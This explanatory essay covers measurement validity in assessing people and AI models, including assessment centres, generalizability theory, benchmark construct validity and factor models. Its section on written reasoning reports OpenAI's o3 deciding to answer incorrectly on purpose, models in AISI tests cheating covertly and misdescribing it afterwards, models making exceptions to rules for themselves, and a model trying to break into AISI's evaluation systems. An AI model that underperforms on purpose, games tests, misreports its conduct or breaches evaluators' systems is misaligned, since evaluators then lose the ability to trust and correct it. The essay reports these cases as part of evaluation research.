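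*From Tasks to Traits* (2026) tested this on an assessment centre exercise, in which 363 people took part in short online group discussions. Software transcribed the recordings, and Gemini 2.0 Flash inferred each person's intelligence, narcissism and five main personality traits. Averages over four runs had reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.92. Averaging accounts for part of that. If four runs together have reliability *R*, the standard formula for a single run is

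R / (4 − 3R)

which gives only 0.43 to 0.74.

The averaged ratings correlated weakly with trait tests. The correlations were 0.20 for openness and intelligence, 0.12 to 0.16 for narcissism, extraversion and agreeableness, and 0.07 to 0.11 for emotional stability and conscientiousness. At 0.20, the person with the higher rating would also have the higher test score in about 56% of pairs of people, if ratings and scores both follow a bell curve. Random error in the ratings cannot be the main reason the correlations are weak, because correcting for it would raise 0.20 only to between 0.21 and 0.23.

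Trained human raters judged 100 of the same transcripts, and for most traits their ratings matched the tests slightly less well than the model's did, so the results don't show that the model read the transcripts badly. A brief discussion may contain little information about how conscientious somebody is, and a transcript omits tone and expression. The study concludes that the ratings are not good enough to select people on their own, also citing differences between men and women and a failure to separate the traits clearly.

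### Whether written reasoning is a faithful record

Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people arrive at their answers, and a model's written reasoning sometimes makes this possible. Kirgis and colleagues quote a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a good result in physics would count against it, and that it "should intentionally answer incorrectly". Someone who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was weak at physics.

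The absence of such a passage proves little, because models in AISI's transcripts often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote anything before those that AISI classed as cheating. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

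A model can mention the rules in its reasoning and still break them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Such passages help evaluators tell whether a model misunderstood a rule or disregarded it, which they often cannot determine from its actions alone.

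An agent's actions are better evidence of what it did than its statements are. In one AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt failed, but it set off a security alert that did not depend on anything the model had written about its intentions.

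## How much performance depends on the task and the setting

Even a complete transcript shows only how an agent did one task under one set of conditions. The agent might do much worse on a similar task, or on the same task with different tools or instructions. Employers face the same uncertainty about people. Psychologists have studied it closely at assessment centres, where trained assessors rate candidates for a job or promotion as they do several simulated work tasks.

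### One competency, several exercises

Suppose Ines and Tomas both want to lead a team. At an assessment centre, they join a group discussion, calm an upset employee played by an actor, and work through a manager's inbox. After each exercise, assessors rate them on the same competencies, such as communication, planning and judgment. The centre averages each person's communication ratings across the exercises and reports the result as their communication skill.

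Dewberry (2024), in *Assessment centers do not measure competencies*, traces assessment centres to the selection of German officers around 1930. To judge a candidate's whole personality, military psychologists watched him on obstacle courses and photographed his face with a hidden camera while he pulled on an electrified spring. Modern centres are supposed to give a separate score for each competency, and employers use these scores to decide whom to promote and what training people need.

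If the scores mean what their labels suggest, Ines's communication ratings from different exercises should agree more closely with one another than with her planning ratings. In 1982 the psychologists Sackett and Dreher found that ratings instead clustered by exercise, whatever the competency. Critics objected that the analysis was inappropriate and the centres were unusual, so *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings* looked at two new sets of data and three studies by other researchers, and found that ratings again clustered mainly by exercise.

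A promotion centre at a large US government organisation shows how lopsided the pattern can be. Putka and Hoffman (2013), in *Clarifying the Contribution of Assessee-, Dimension-, Exercise-, and Assessor-Related Effects*, estimated how much each source contributes to the ratings there. Their estimates imply these correlations between ratings by two different assessors:

| | Same competency | Different competencies |
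|---|---|---|
| Same exercise | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Different exercises | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Two assessors rating the same competency in the same exercise agreed well, so they clearly saw the same things. But Ines's communication rating in the group discussion would predict her communication rating in the role play (0.18) hardly better than it would predict her planning rating there (0.17). It would predict her planning rating in the same discussion much better (0.52).

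### Splitting a score into its sources

Putka and Hoffman used *generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and other psychologists developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It divides the variation in scores into parts, called variance components, and assigns each to a source, such as the person, the task or the rater.

| | Group discussion | Inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 8 | 4 |
| Tomas | 5 | 7 |

Ines and Tomas both average 6, so these scores show no general difference between them. The discussion was slightly easier, averaging 6.5 compared with 5.5 for the inbox, but this favours neither of them because they each did both exercises. Ines did better in the discussion and Tomas did better with the inbox. This difference is a *person-by-task* effect if it would happen again, but if it was luck, it belongs to the residual, the part of the score that no named source explains. Only repeating the exercises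 could show which it was.

When everyone does the same *n* tasks once, this formula estimates how well their average scores would agree with their scores on another set of similar tasks:

coefficient = person variance / (person variance + person-by-task variance/*n* + residual variance/*n*)

Suppose the three components are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With one task the coefficient is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3), or 0.20. With ten tasks it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05 + 0.03), or 0.71.

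Running one task ten times is a poor substitute for running ten different tasks. Repetition reduces only the random variation between attempts, because a task that happens to suit a worker will suit them every time.

| Design | Attempts per person | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One task, one run | 1 | 0.20 |
| One task, ten runs | 10 | 0.27 |
| Ten tasks, one run each | 10 | 0.71 |
| Ten tasks, ten runs each | 100 | 0.79 |
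| A hundred tasks, one run each | 100 | 0.96 |

Rerunning a single task, however many times, could not raise the coefficient above 0.29. An evaluator who can afford a hundred attempts should therefore usually try a hundred different tasks once each, if that many good ones exist.

The formula treats changes in score from task to task as error, which is right only for some claims. Putka and Hoffman stress that the researcher has to decide what the scores should generalise to. Ines's poor showing in the role play counts against a claim by the centre that she communicates well in general, but it is irrelevant if the centre claims only that she is good in group discussions.

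### What the competency scores contain

Putka and Hoffman analysed three rounds of the promotion centre, with 633 candidates in all. Assessors had 32 hours of training. Two of them rated each candidate independently, with a new pair for each exercise. For a single rating, the differences between candidates broke down roughly as follows:

- 35% came from how well a candidate did in that exercise, whatever the competency.
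- 23% came from particular combinations, such as communicating well in the group discussion only.
- 17% came from general performance, meaning that some candidates did better at everything.
- 1% came from a competency that carried over between exercises.

Disagreement between assessors and random error made up the remaining 23% or so.

An assessor who likes a candidate in one exercise may give high marks for everything in it, which would also make ratings cluster by exercise. Putka and Hoffman could check how much of the clustering this explained because the assessors worked independently. Only about 2% of the variance came from one assessor's own view of a candidate in one exercise, compared with the 35% on which assessors agreed. Some of that 35% may still be a shared impression, since a confident opening that impressed both assessors could raise all their ratings.

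Two larger studies reached almost the same result. *Everything that you have ever been told about assessment center ratings* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2016) examined 698 candidates and attributed at most 1.11% of the variance to competencies. *Reliability in assessment centres depends on general and exercise performance* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,917 candidates for promotion in the UK police. Dewberry compares these studies with Putka and Hoffman's and with an earlier one of retail workers. The figures below are for competency scores averaged over exercises, because employers use those scores.

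| Source of differences | New Zealand retail | US government | South-East Asia | UK police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General performance | 32% | 34% | 53% | 36% |
| Exercise | 34% | 23% | 25% | 36% |
| Competency in a particular exercise | not estimated | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| Competency across exercises | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Unreliable differences | 32% | 26% | 11% | 25% |

Adding exercises would make the competency scores more reliable but not much more informative about competencies. In Putka and Hoffman's data, general performance accounts for 17.2% of the variance in single ratings, and competencies account for 1.1%. Apart from assessors' biases, these are the only parts of a rating that carry over from one exercise to another. Averaging over a hundred exercises would not change their ratio, so general performance would still make up about 94% of the two combined.

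In the police study, the reliability of the ratings depended on what they were meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues calculated it in two ways from the same ratings. When they counted performance in particular exercises as part of what the centre was trying to measure, the average reliability was 0.91. When they counted only what carried over between exercises, it was 0.38. Even 0.38 overstates how reliably the ratings measure separate competencies, because it includes general performance. When a manager tells Ines that her communication is better than her planning, her general performance cancels out, so the comparison rests on the 1%.

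### The argument over dropping competency scores

Dewberry concludes that employers should stop using assessment centres to measure competencies. At least 98% of the variance in the averaged scores is unrelated to stable competencies, and Dewberry considers the matter settled "beyond reasonable doubt". If employers rely on these scores, a candidate might miss a promotion because of a low planning score, or spend a year working on a weakness they don't have.

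The psychologist Charles Lance had made a similar proposal in 2008, and most of the experts the journal invited to comment disagreed. Dewberry spends much of the article answering those replies with the newer evidence.

Some defenders blame badly designed centres. Rupp, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *An epistemology for assessment and development*, cite research showing that assessors can reliably tell apart only three to five competencies, while working centres often ask them to assess 10 to 12 and sometimes 20. Overloading assessors probably makes matters worse, but the South-East Asian centre used only six competencies and trained its assessors for two days, and the competencies still contributed about 1%.

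Schneider (1990), in *Understanding Assessment Center Dimension and Exercise Constructs*, designed an assessment centre for 89 high school students using earlier researchers' advice on scoring, training and reducing the load on assessors, but the competencies were no easier to detect than in previous studies. Schneider also tried to find out which features of an exercise explained its effect. Whether the exercise was a group discussion or a role play accounted for 16% of the variance due to exercises, and whether it required cooperation or competition accounted for almost none, which left most of that variance unexplained.

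A more promising defence is that the competencies are too narrow. *Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers* (Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues, 2011) grouped similar competencies, such as analysis and judgment, and used factor analysis, which identifies ratings that rise and fall together. Across four samples, the broad groups accounted for an average of 13% of the variance in ratings, compared with 14% for general performance and 41% for exercises. The groups also helped to predict managers' effectiveness and success beyond what exercises and general performance predicted.

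Dewberry objects that factor analysis cannot separate a competency from its combination with a particular exercise, so the 13% may include both. The police study supports this objection. It sorted 11 competencies into four broad groups, and the groups accounted for no more than 1.3% of the variance in the averaged scores in any of its ten samples. But the objection doesn't fully undermine the prediction result, because Hoffman and colleagues' broad groups, whatever they contained, provided information about managers' success that the other parts of the ratings did not.

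Earlier evidence that competency scores predict success, including *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions* (Meriac and Hoffman, 2008), is easier to discount. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that such research did not separate competencies from exercises and general performance. If a manager's planning and communication scores both mostly reflect general performance, either score will predict the manager's success reasonably well.

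Another possibility is that competencies are real but appear only when a situation calls for them, just as a talkative person may be quiet at a funeral. This would explain why particular combinations of competency and exercise account for 15% of the variance in the US scores and 9% in the South-East Asian ones.

Dewberry suspects an artefact instead, because each exercise in these centres covers only some of the competencies. If Ines does well in the group discussion, her scores rise only for the competencies that assessors rate there, which could look like a special talent for those competencies. That explanation of Putka and Hoffman's figure seems doubtful. They fitted their model to the separate ratings from each exercise and included a term for how well a candidate did in the exercise as a whole, which should absorb most of the benefit of a good discussion.

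A centre that rates every competency in every exercise would be a better test. The New Zealand centre did this, but its analysis left out the combinations. The police figure of 2% is also inconclusive, because it covers only the four broad groups. Each exercise had one agreed rating per competency, so the model could not separate the narrower combinations from random error.

Even if the combinations are real, employers would find them awkward to use. A centre that assessed ten competencies in each of five exercises would give each candidate 50 separate results, none of which would show how the candidate would communicate in a situation the centre had not simulated.

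The four studies are not fully independent, since Jackson led three of them and Dewberry co-authored two. But Putka and Hoffman worked separately and also found that competencies contributed almost nothing across exercises, although they were more willing to see value in the combinations. The case against reporting averaged competency scores therefore looks very strong. It applies only to the method of measurement, however, and people may still differ in planning ability in ways that three short exercises fail to detect.

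### Why the ratings still predict job performance

Assessment centres do help employers choose people. Schneider cites a meta-analysis by Gaugler and colleagues that found an average correlation of 0.37 with later outcomes, after statistical corrections. For ratings of a person's potential, the correlation was 0.53. It seems strange that a centre could predict success without measuring the competencies it was built to assess.

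This is probably because the predictions usually come from a candidate's overall rating, which averages over all the exercises and competencies. In Putka and Hoffman's data, general performance makes up 51% of the variance in overall ratings, performance in the exercises 35%, and competencies across exercises 0.4%. People who do well at many simulated tasks tend to do well at many real ones, and the exercises resemble parts of the job. It is less clear why some people are good at nearly everything, though Dewberry suggests that intelligence and personality may play a part.

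A centre's overall rating can therefore predict well even if the centre has no evidence for its separate scores. Similarly, if an AI benchmark reports "planning", "reasoning" and "tool use" scores alongside a total, the total might predict very well how useful a model will be even if the three scores are interchangeable.

Dewberry would keep the exercises but score people on how well they do each one, rather than on competencies. A centre for future managers might report how well Ines coached an employee and drafted a business plan, and make no claim about her "leadership". These scores would be clearer, but they would apply to fewer situations. Employers like competencies because they seem to cover jobs that no exercise resembles, so an employer who gives them up has to choose more carefully which tasks to simulate.

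### Changes that should make no difference

People can reasonably disagree about whether variation between exercises is error, because exercises can bring out real differences between people, but a file format can't. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring* (Rhea et al., 2022) audited Crystal and Humantic AI, two products that infer job applicants' personalities from documents such as résumés. Rhea and colleagues changed details that had nothing to do with personality and compared the scores for the same person. Crystal often scored the same résumé differently as a PDF and as plain text. They judged both products too unstable to be valid tests.

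An employer would probably not notice this, because each applicant normally sends one file. If Ines sends a PDF and Tomas pastes in his text, a difference in their scores caused by the formats would look like a difference in personality. Asking everyone for a PDF would make the comparison fairer, but it would not show that the scores from PDFs are accurate.

How a task is given to a language model can matter just as much. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues found several examples while developing a test of how well people work with AI (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026). They ran one current model about 700 times on draft questions, usually with only five or ten runs per condition.

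In 9 of 10 runs on one question, the model left a fault in its work that a careful person would have removed. Peh and colleagues then added six facts to fill gaps in the materials. These didn't change what a human candidate had to do, but the model's rate fell to 4 in 10. When they gave the model the materials in pieces instead of all at once, the fault appeared in all 10 runs.

If each of these rates comes from ten runs, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 9 and 4 about 6% of the time, and a gap as large as the one between 4 and 10 about 1% of the time. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect of splitting up the materials than for the effect of the six facts. Splitting up the materials is also a simple change of scaffold, since it changed only how they were delivered and not the model or the question.

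Another question included two sentences that hinted at what the candidate should notice. With them, the model mostly handed a decision back to the person responsible for it. Without them, it recommended a course of action itself in 7 or 8 runs out of 10.

But wording did not always matter. Peh and colleagues also had an agent handle messages overnight, including demands for refunds and fake instructions to cancel orders. They tried giving the agent careful instructions, AI-written instructions, and a single line of instructions. It behaved safely with all three.

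The effect of a prompt depends on the task, much as Ines's performance depends on the exercise. An evaluator therefore cannot measure how much a better prompt raises the score on one task and apply the same correction to every other score. The evaluator has to vary the prompts across many tasks to estimate both the average effect of wording and how much that effect changes from task to task.

### The person or the tool

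Peh and colleagues are mainly concerned with tests in which candidates may use AI. A candidate can paste the question into the AI and submit its answer, and if that answer passes, the test has measured the AI's skill instead of the candidate's.

They call the chance of passing without using any of the skill in question the *AI floor*. They assume that people who can do the human part of a task will pass, and that everybody else will submit the AI's work:

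chance of passing = floor + (1 − floor) × chance of being able to do the human part

Suppose Ines can do the human part of 40% of the tasks and Tomas 80%. If the AI never passes by itself, they pass 40% and 80%. If it passes half the time, they pass 70% and 90%, so the gap halves. If it passes 90% of the time, they pass 94% and 98%, and the test hardly distinguishes them. Real results will be less tidy because many candidates will edit the AI's work a little, but the AI's own pass rate should still compress their scores.

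With a success-rate floor of one half, a test must be three times as long to give the same precision as a test with no floor, at least for people whose skill matches the difficulty of the tasks. The general multiplier is (1 + floor) / (1 − floor).

Test designers can estimate the floor before any candidate sees a task by giving the task to the AI several times and marking the results. If the AI fails all five of five runs, they can be 95% confident only that the floor is below 0.45. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.10, they need 29 failures in a row. Peh and colleagues' screening uses five runs, so it catches tasks that the AI usually passes but cannot establish that the floor is low.

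They also have to consider more than the laziest way of copying. Ten of the 16 questions that Peh and colleagues drafted held up, through the candidate's work itself, against someone who pasted the question into an AI once and sent back the answer. Only three of those ten held up in every condition when the simulated candidate used the best low-effort method the researchers could devise, such as passing each new message on to the AI. Two of those three had qualified on their design alone, without any test runs.

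Their remedy is to switch off the AI and ask candidates further questions about what their submitted work says or does. An accurate description counts as right even if the work is wrong. This separates people who made a mistake from people who don't know what they submitted. Peh and colleagues cite a study of programming students in which about a third struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

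All this evidence comes from simulated candidates and one model, and an AI assistant marked most of the runs. Peh and colleagues also work for the institute developing the test as a commercial product. Nobody has yet shown that the scores match how well people use AI at work.

Customers care whether a report is right, so an employer can reasonably assess Tomas and his AI as a pair, without separating his skill from the AI's, as long as they stay together. If the company switches to another AI, or Tomas moves to a job where he can't use one, the employer needs to know how much of the performance was his. Peh and colleagues cite work by Riedl and Weidmann suggesting that people's ability with AI is a different trait from their ability alone, so a test taken without AI would not measure his contribution either.

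### The model or the scaffold

A benchmark score has the same ambiguity, because it comes from a model working with a particular scaffold and a limit on how much text it may process, usually counted in tokens. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 100 tasks under four sets of conditions:

| Scaffold | Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Small | 40% | 45% |
| Plain | Large | 44% | 49% |
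| Elaborate | Small | 50% | 55% |
| Elaborate | Large | 70% | 75% |

Model B scores five points higher than Model A under all four sets of conditions. But if A's developer advertises the result in the bottom row and an outsider tests B under the conditions in the top row, A appears to lead by 70% to 45%, and rerunning those two tests would not reveal the mistake.

The evaluator can estimate each effect from the full table. For model A, the elaborate scaffold adds 18 points on average (60% compared with 42%), and the larger budget adds 12 (57% compared with 45%). These averages don't show that the benefit of the larger budget depends on the scaffold. It adds only 4 points with the plain scaffold but 20 with the elaborate one. A customer who tried the larger budget with the plain scaffold might wrongly conclude that extra tokens are a waste of money.

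Few employers could test people on the same tasks under several conditions, because a candidate who repeats an exercise remembers it and may be tired or bored. If the evaluator clears a model's memory between runs, the model can attempt 100 tasks under four conditions, and those 400 runs may take a few hours. Evaluators can therefore measure person-by-task effects, prompt effects and random error separately, which assessment centres often cannot do.

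The idea of a floor also applies to AI evaluations. Evaluators can run a benchmark with a trivial strategy, or put a much weaker model in the same scaffold, and see how much of the score remains. The benchmark that gave full marks for an empty submission had a floor of 1, so it could not measure capability. If an old model scores 65% with the new scaffold and the new model scores 70%, the scaffold accounts for most of the new model's score.

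Randomness in the AI also means that tests of people working with it need more tasks. Each candidate uses the AI once on each task, and one may get a worse answer than another to the same question. Peh and colleagues add this luck to the coefficient as a separate source of error. Suppose differences between people contribute 0.2 to the variance, person-by-task effects 0.4, the AI's randomness 0.2 and inconsistent marking 0.2. The test would then need 16 tasks to reach a coefficient of 0.80, compared with 12 without the AI's randomness. The designers can estimate this component in advance by sending the same input to the AI many times, which they could not do with a human partner.

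Cheap reruns leave two problems unsolved. One is that the coefficient depends on which models the evaluator compares. In the earlier example, ten tasks gave a coefficient of 0.71 when the variance between performers was 0.2. If the evaluator drops the weaker models and the variance among the rest is 0.05, the same ten tasks give only 0.38, assuming the other components don't change. A benchmark that reliably separates this year's models from those of two years ago may therefore be nearly useless for choosing between the best two.

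The other problem is deciding which conditions to include. There is no natural list of all possible scaffolds to sample from, and averaging over several poor ones would understate what a skilled user can get from a model. A company that will use one scaffold should test the models with that one. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help criminals attack a computer network needs the best result anyone could get from it, rather than an average over conditions, however precise. Peh and colleagues look for the most effective way of copying for the same reason.

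## How many scores are combined into a named ability

After an evaluator runs a model on enough tasks, someone has to decide what to call the result. A developer might average a model's scores on physics problems, logic puzzles and olympiad questions and call the average "reasoning". Readers may then trust the model with a complicated legal dispute, because they would trust a person who reasons well.

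### What benchmark designers say they measure

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well benchmark designers support names like this. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to screen out most of these, for instance because they measured speed instead of capability. Then 29 experts read the remaining 522, kept 445, and answered the same questions about each.

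| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Artificial tasks only | 28.5% |
| Tasks chosen for convenience | 12.3% entirely, another 27.0% partly |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

When designers defined what a benchmark measured, 47.8% of the definitions concerned something researchers disagree about, such as "harmlessness". Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept (0.782 × 0.522).

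Choosing tasks for convenience can change what a score measures. Some designers take questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks also require answers in a fixed format, so a model can lose marks for mathematics because it misplaced a bracket.

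Two reviewers coded each of 46 articles, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time, so the review's percentages are approximate. The review also stops at 2024, and practice may have improved since. Of the faults it found, missing statistics are the easiest to fix. Defining a term such as "harmlessness" is harder because more data will not settle what it means.

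### From correlated scores to a factor

Any one benchmark may have these faults, so researchers also look for patterns across many of them. Their usual tool is a *factor model*, which psychologists developed for human tests. A factor is an unobserved quantity that would explain why scores on several tests rise and fall together. With a single factor,

score on a benchmark = loading × factor + error

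The loading is how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, and the error is everything specific to that benchmark, including luck. If the scores and the factor are in standard units and the errors are unrelated, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). With several factors, each benchmark has a loading on each factor, and the contributions add up. In exploratory factor analysis, software finds the loadings. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers say in advance which benchmarks should depend on which factor, then test whether the data fit.

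*Item response theory* applies a similar idea to single questions. In its two-parameter version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P(correct) is the probability of a right answer, and exp is the exponential function. θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and *b* is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If their ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when *a* is 1 and 95% when *a* is 3.

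The formula does not define what θ represents. Calling θ "reasoning" instead of "debugging" leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as does adding 5 to every test-taker's θ and every question's *b*.

Correlated scores do not show that a common ability exists. If AI models differ in three unrelated skills, and each of three tests requires a different pair of them, then any two tests share a skill. Scores on all three tests can therefore correlate even though no single skill is common to them all.

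| Test | Calculating | Recalling facts | Following a long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics problems | yes | yes | no |
| Company accounts | yes | no | yes |
| Contract questions | no | yes | yes |

If the skills vary equally and each score is the sum of two skills, every pair of tests correlates 0.50, because each pair shares one skill. A single factor with a loading of 0.71 on every test reproduces those correlations perfectly (0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.50). Somebody could name that factor "reasoning", and nobody could tell from the three correlations alone that no such ability exists.

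An experiment could test whether the three scores reflect a common ability. If a developer trains one of the models to calculate better, its physics and accounts scores will rise but its contract score will not change. Improving a real common ability would raise all three.

### Model size as a hidden factor

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmark scores for 591 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. They put the average correlation between people's scores on different cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. They first tried to group the benchmarks by the abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition, but could not get an acceptable fit. They ended up with two factors and named the one that loaded heavily on every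 benchmark "Artificial General Ability".

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) thinks this general factor is mainly a stand-in for model size. AI models vary enormously in their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. People have no comparable design setting. Researchers who leave size out of the analysis may find its effect in the scores and label it an ability. Ilić and Gignac's data only partly support this view, because size explained about a quarter of the variation in their general factor.

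In computer science, *scaling laws* predict a model's performance from its size. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed an extension that condenses each model's benchmark scores into a few "capability" numbers, then uses those to predict performance on other tasks. They condense the scores with principal component analysis, which makes no allowance for measurement error. If a benchmark marks "12.0" wrong because the answer key has "12", the lost marks can go into that benchmark's error term in a factor model, but here they have to count as a lack of capability.

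Kearns combined the two approaches in what he calls the structured capabilities model:

capability = weight × log(size) + the part that size does not explain

score = loadings × capabilities + error

Size therefore influences scores only through capabilities, and each benchmark has its own error term. Kearns also transformed the scores to account for guessing and for the S-shaped curve that performance tends to follow as size increases, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off.

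He tried this on 4,395 models from the leaderboard and 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, including detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Each analysis had five factors. The table shows the largest factors' shares of the variation that all five explain together.

| Analysis | Largest factors |
|---|---|
| Straight-line, without size | 72%, 16% |
| S-shaped, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% |
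| S-shaped, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be an illusion, but the factor had already broken up in the middle row, when he had switched to the S-shaped relation and not yet added size. The three factors in the last row still follow size fairly closely. In a separate check, removing the effect of size from each puzzle score lowered the average correlation between puzzles from 0.64 to 0.48, which leaves plenty of shared variation. Some of that variation may still reflect scale, because a parameter count omits how much text a model learned from and how good the training was.

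Adding size improved two standard statistics that combine accuracy with a penalty for complexity, but the version without size reproduced the observed correlations slightly better. All the versions fitted acceptably by the usual conventions.

Kearns also ran a harder test, predicting scores on puzzles left out of the estimates. He left out one set of puzzles at a time, used the other 18 to estimate each model's capabilities, and predicted the top fifth of scores on the missing set from the lower four-fifths. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for the method based on Ruan's, and 3.56 for size alone. His method did better than the Ruan-based one on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the gap in the averages came from a single set. The results suggest that estimated capabilities predict scores on new puzzles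 much better than size does, but they don't yet show that Kearns's way of estimating them is better than the Ruan-based one.

Kearns's factors are also hard to name. The first depends most on counting objects, evaluating simple formulas and recommending films. Kearns suggests what these tasks have in common, but he did so after seeing the loadings, and he says a confirmatory test is still to come.

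### Thousands of models, far fewer independent ones

A sample of 4,395 models contains much less information than a sample of 4,395 people, because anyone can download an open model, adjust it slightly and submit it as a new one. The 4,576 entries on the final version of the leaderboard used only 64 different architectures.

If a dataset contains 100 lightly altered copies of a model that is good at debugging and translation, and 100 of another that is bad at both, debugging and translation scores will correlate almost perfectly across the 200 entries. But the dataset effectively contains only two observations, and with two observations, any two benchmarks that separate them will correlate perfectly, whether or not the skills are related.

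Survey statisticians have a formula for samples like this. If *n* models come in families of *m*, and scores within a family correlate *r*, then for estimating an average they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

unrelated models. If each architecture were a family of equal size and *r* were 0.5, the 4,395 models would be worth about 126. The formula is only a rough guide to the precision of factor loadings, but a study that treats every entry as independent will be much too confident.

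Ilić and Gignac partly addressed this problem by removing near-duplicates, which cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591. But models from different companies still share training text and methods. Developers may also publish only the models that did well in their own tests, which distorts correlations and can narrow the range of ability. For these reasons, and because models change so quickly, Kearns doubts that there is a stable "population" of models to which such results could apply.

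More entries from the same leaderboard will not help much. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used confirmatory factor analysis and generalizability theory on more than 4,000 of its models to separate real differences in capability from artefacts of evaluation. That is the right goal, but agreement between studies that all use this leaderboard is weaker evidence than it appears. A better check is to fit the factors with whole model families left out, then see whether the same pattern appears in those families.

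### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a model

When a model takes a test designed for people, its score means what a person's would only if the test has *measurement invariance*, meaning it relates to its construct in the same way in both groups. Researchers usually check this in three stages. First, the same questions should group together for people and models, since otherwise there may be no common construct to compare. Second, the questions should have the same loadings in both groups. Third, people and models with equal ability should get the same average score on each question, since otherwise equal scores can reflect unequal abilities.

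Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, compared 931 high school students with six chatbots on a chemistry test. An item shows differential functioning if test-takers from two groups have different chances of getting it right even though they do equally well on the rest of the test. One of their methods flagged 10 of the 22 questions. Four were easier for the chatbots and six were harder. These are the success rates for some of the flagged questions:

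| | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Question 17 | 48% | 98% |
| Question 19 | 37% | 80% |
| Question 6 | 92% | 48% |
| Question 22 | 66% | 24% |
| All 22 questions | 71% | 76% |

The students' and chatbots' total scores are close, but they don't support the same predictions. Nearly every student gets question 6 right, so a student who gets it wrong probably knows little chemistry. A chatbot that gets it wrong may still do very well on the harder questions. Some of this difference may come from the chatbots having to read the test's figures from a file, rather than from what they know about chemistry.

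The chatbot side of the comparison is also weaker than it seems. Zeinfeld and colleagues ran each of six chatbots 20 times and treated the 120 results as 120 test-takers. If runs of the same chatbot correlate at 0.9, then by the formula for families the 120 results carry only as much information as about seven independent test-takers. The comparison therefore describes those six chatbots, half of which were already old, better than it describes chatbots in general.

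Invariance can fail even when only models take the test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the difficulty of the same questions in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems, an average of 48.3% of the questions tested shifted significantly in difficulty across ten languages, after a correction for overall differences between the languages. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the average across six languages was 31.8%, and the figure for Swahili was 69%. The typical shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points. A θ estimated from English questions therefore cannot be used in place of one estimated from Swahili questions.

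In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to expect such failures. Test designers calibrate their questions on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and models do not belong to it. The construct itself may also not apply to models, because theories of human traits summarise the behaviour of beings with bodies and social lives. They conclude that nobody should read a model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait until researchers have revalidated the test for models.

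*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared the structure of people's answers to two personality questionnaires with the structure of three language models' answers, and found that the questionnaires did not validly measure similar constructs in the models. Contreras describes an earlier study in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models a Big Five personality inventory. The answers looked consistent by the usual reliability measure, but they did not form the five groups that human answers form.

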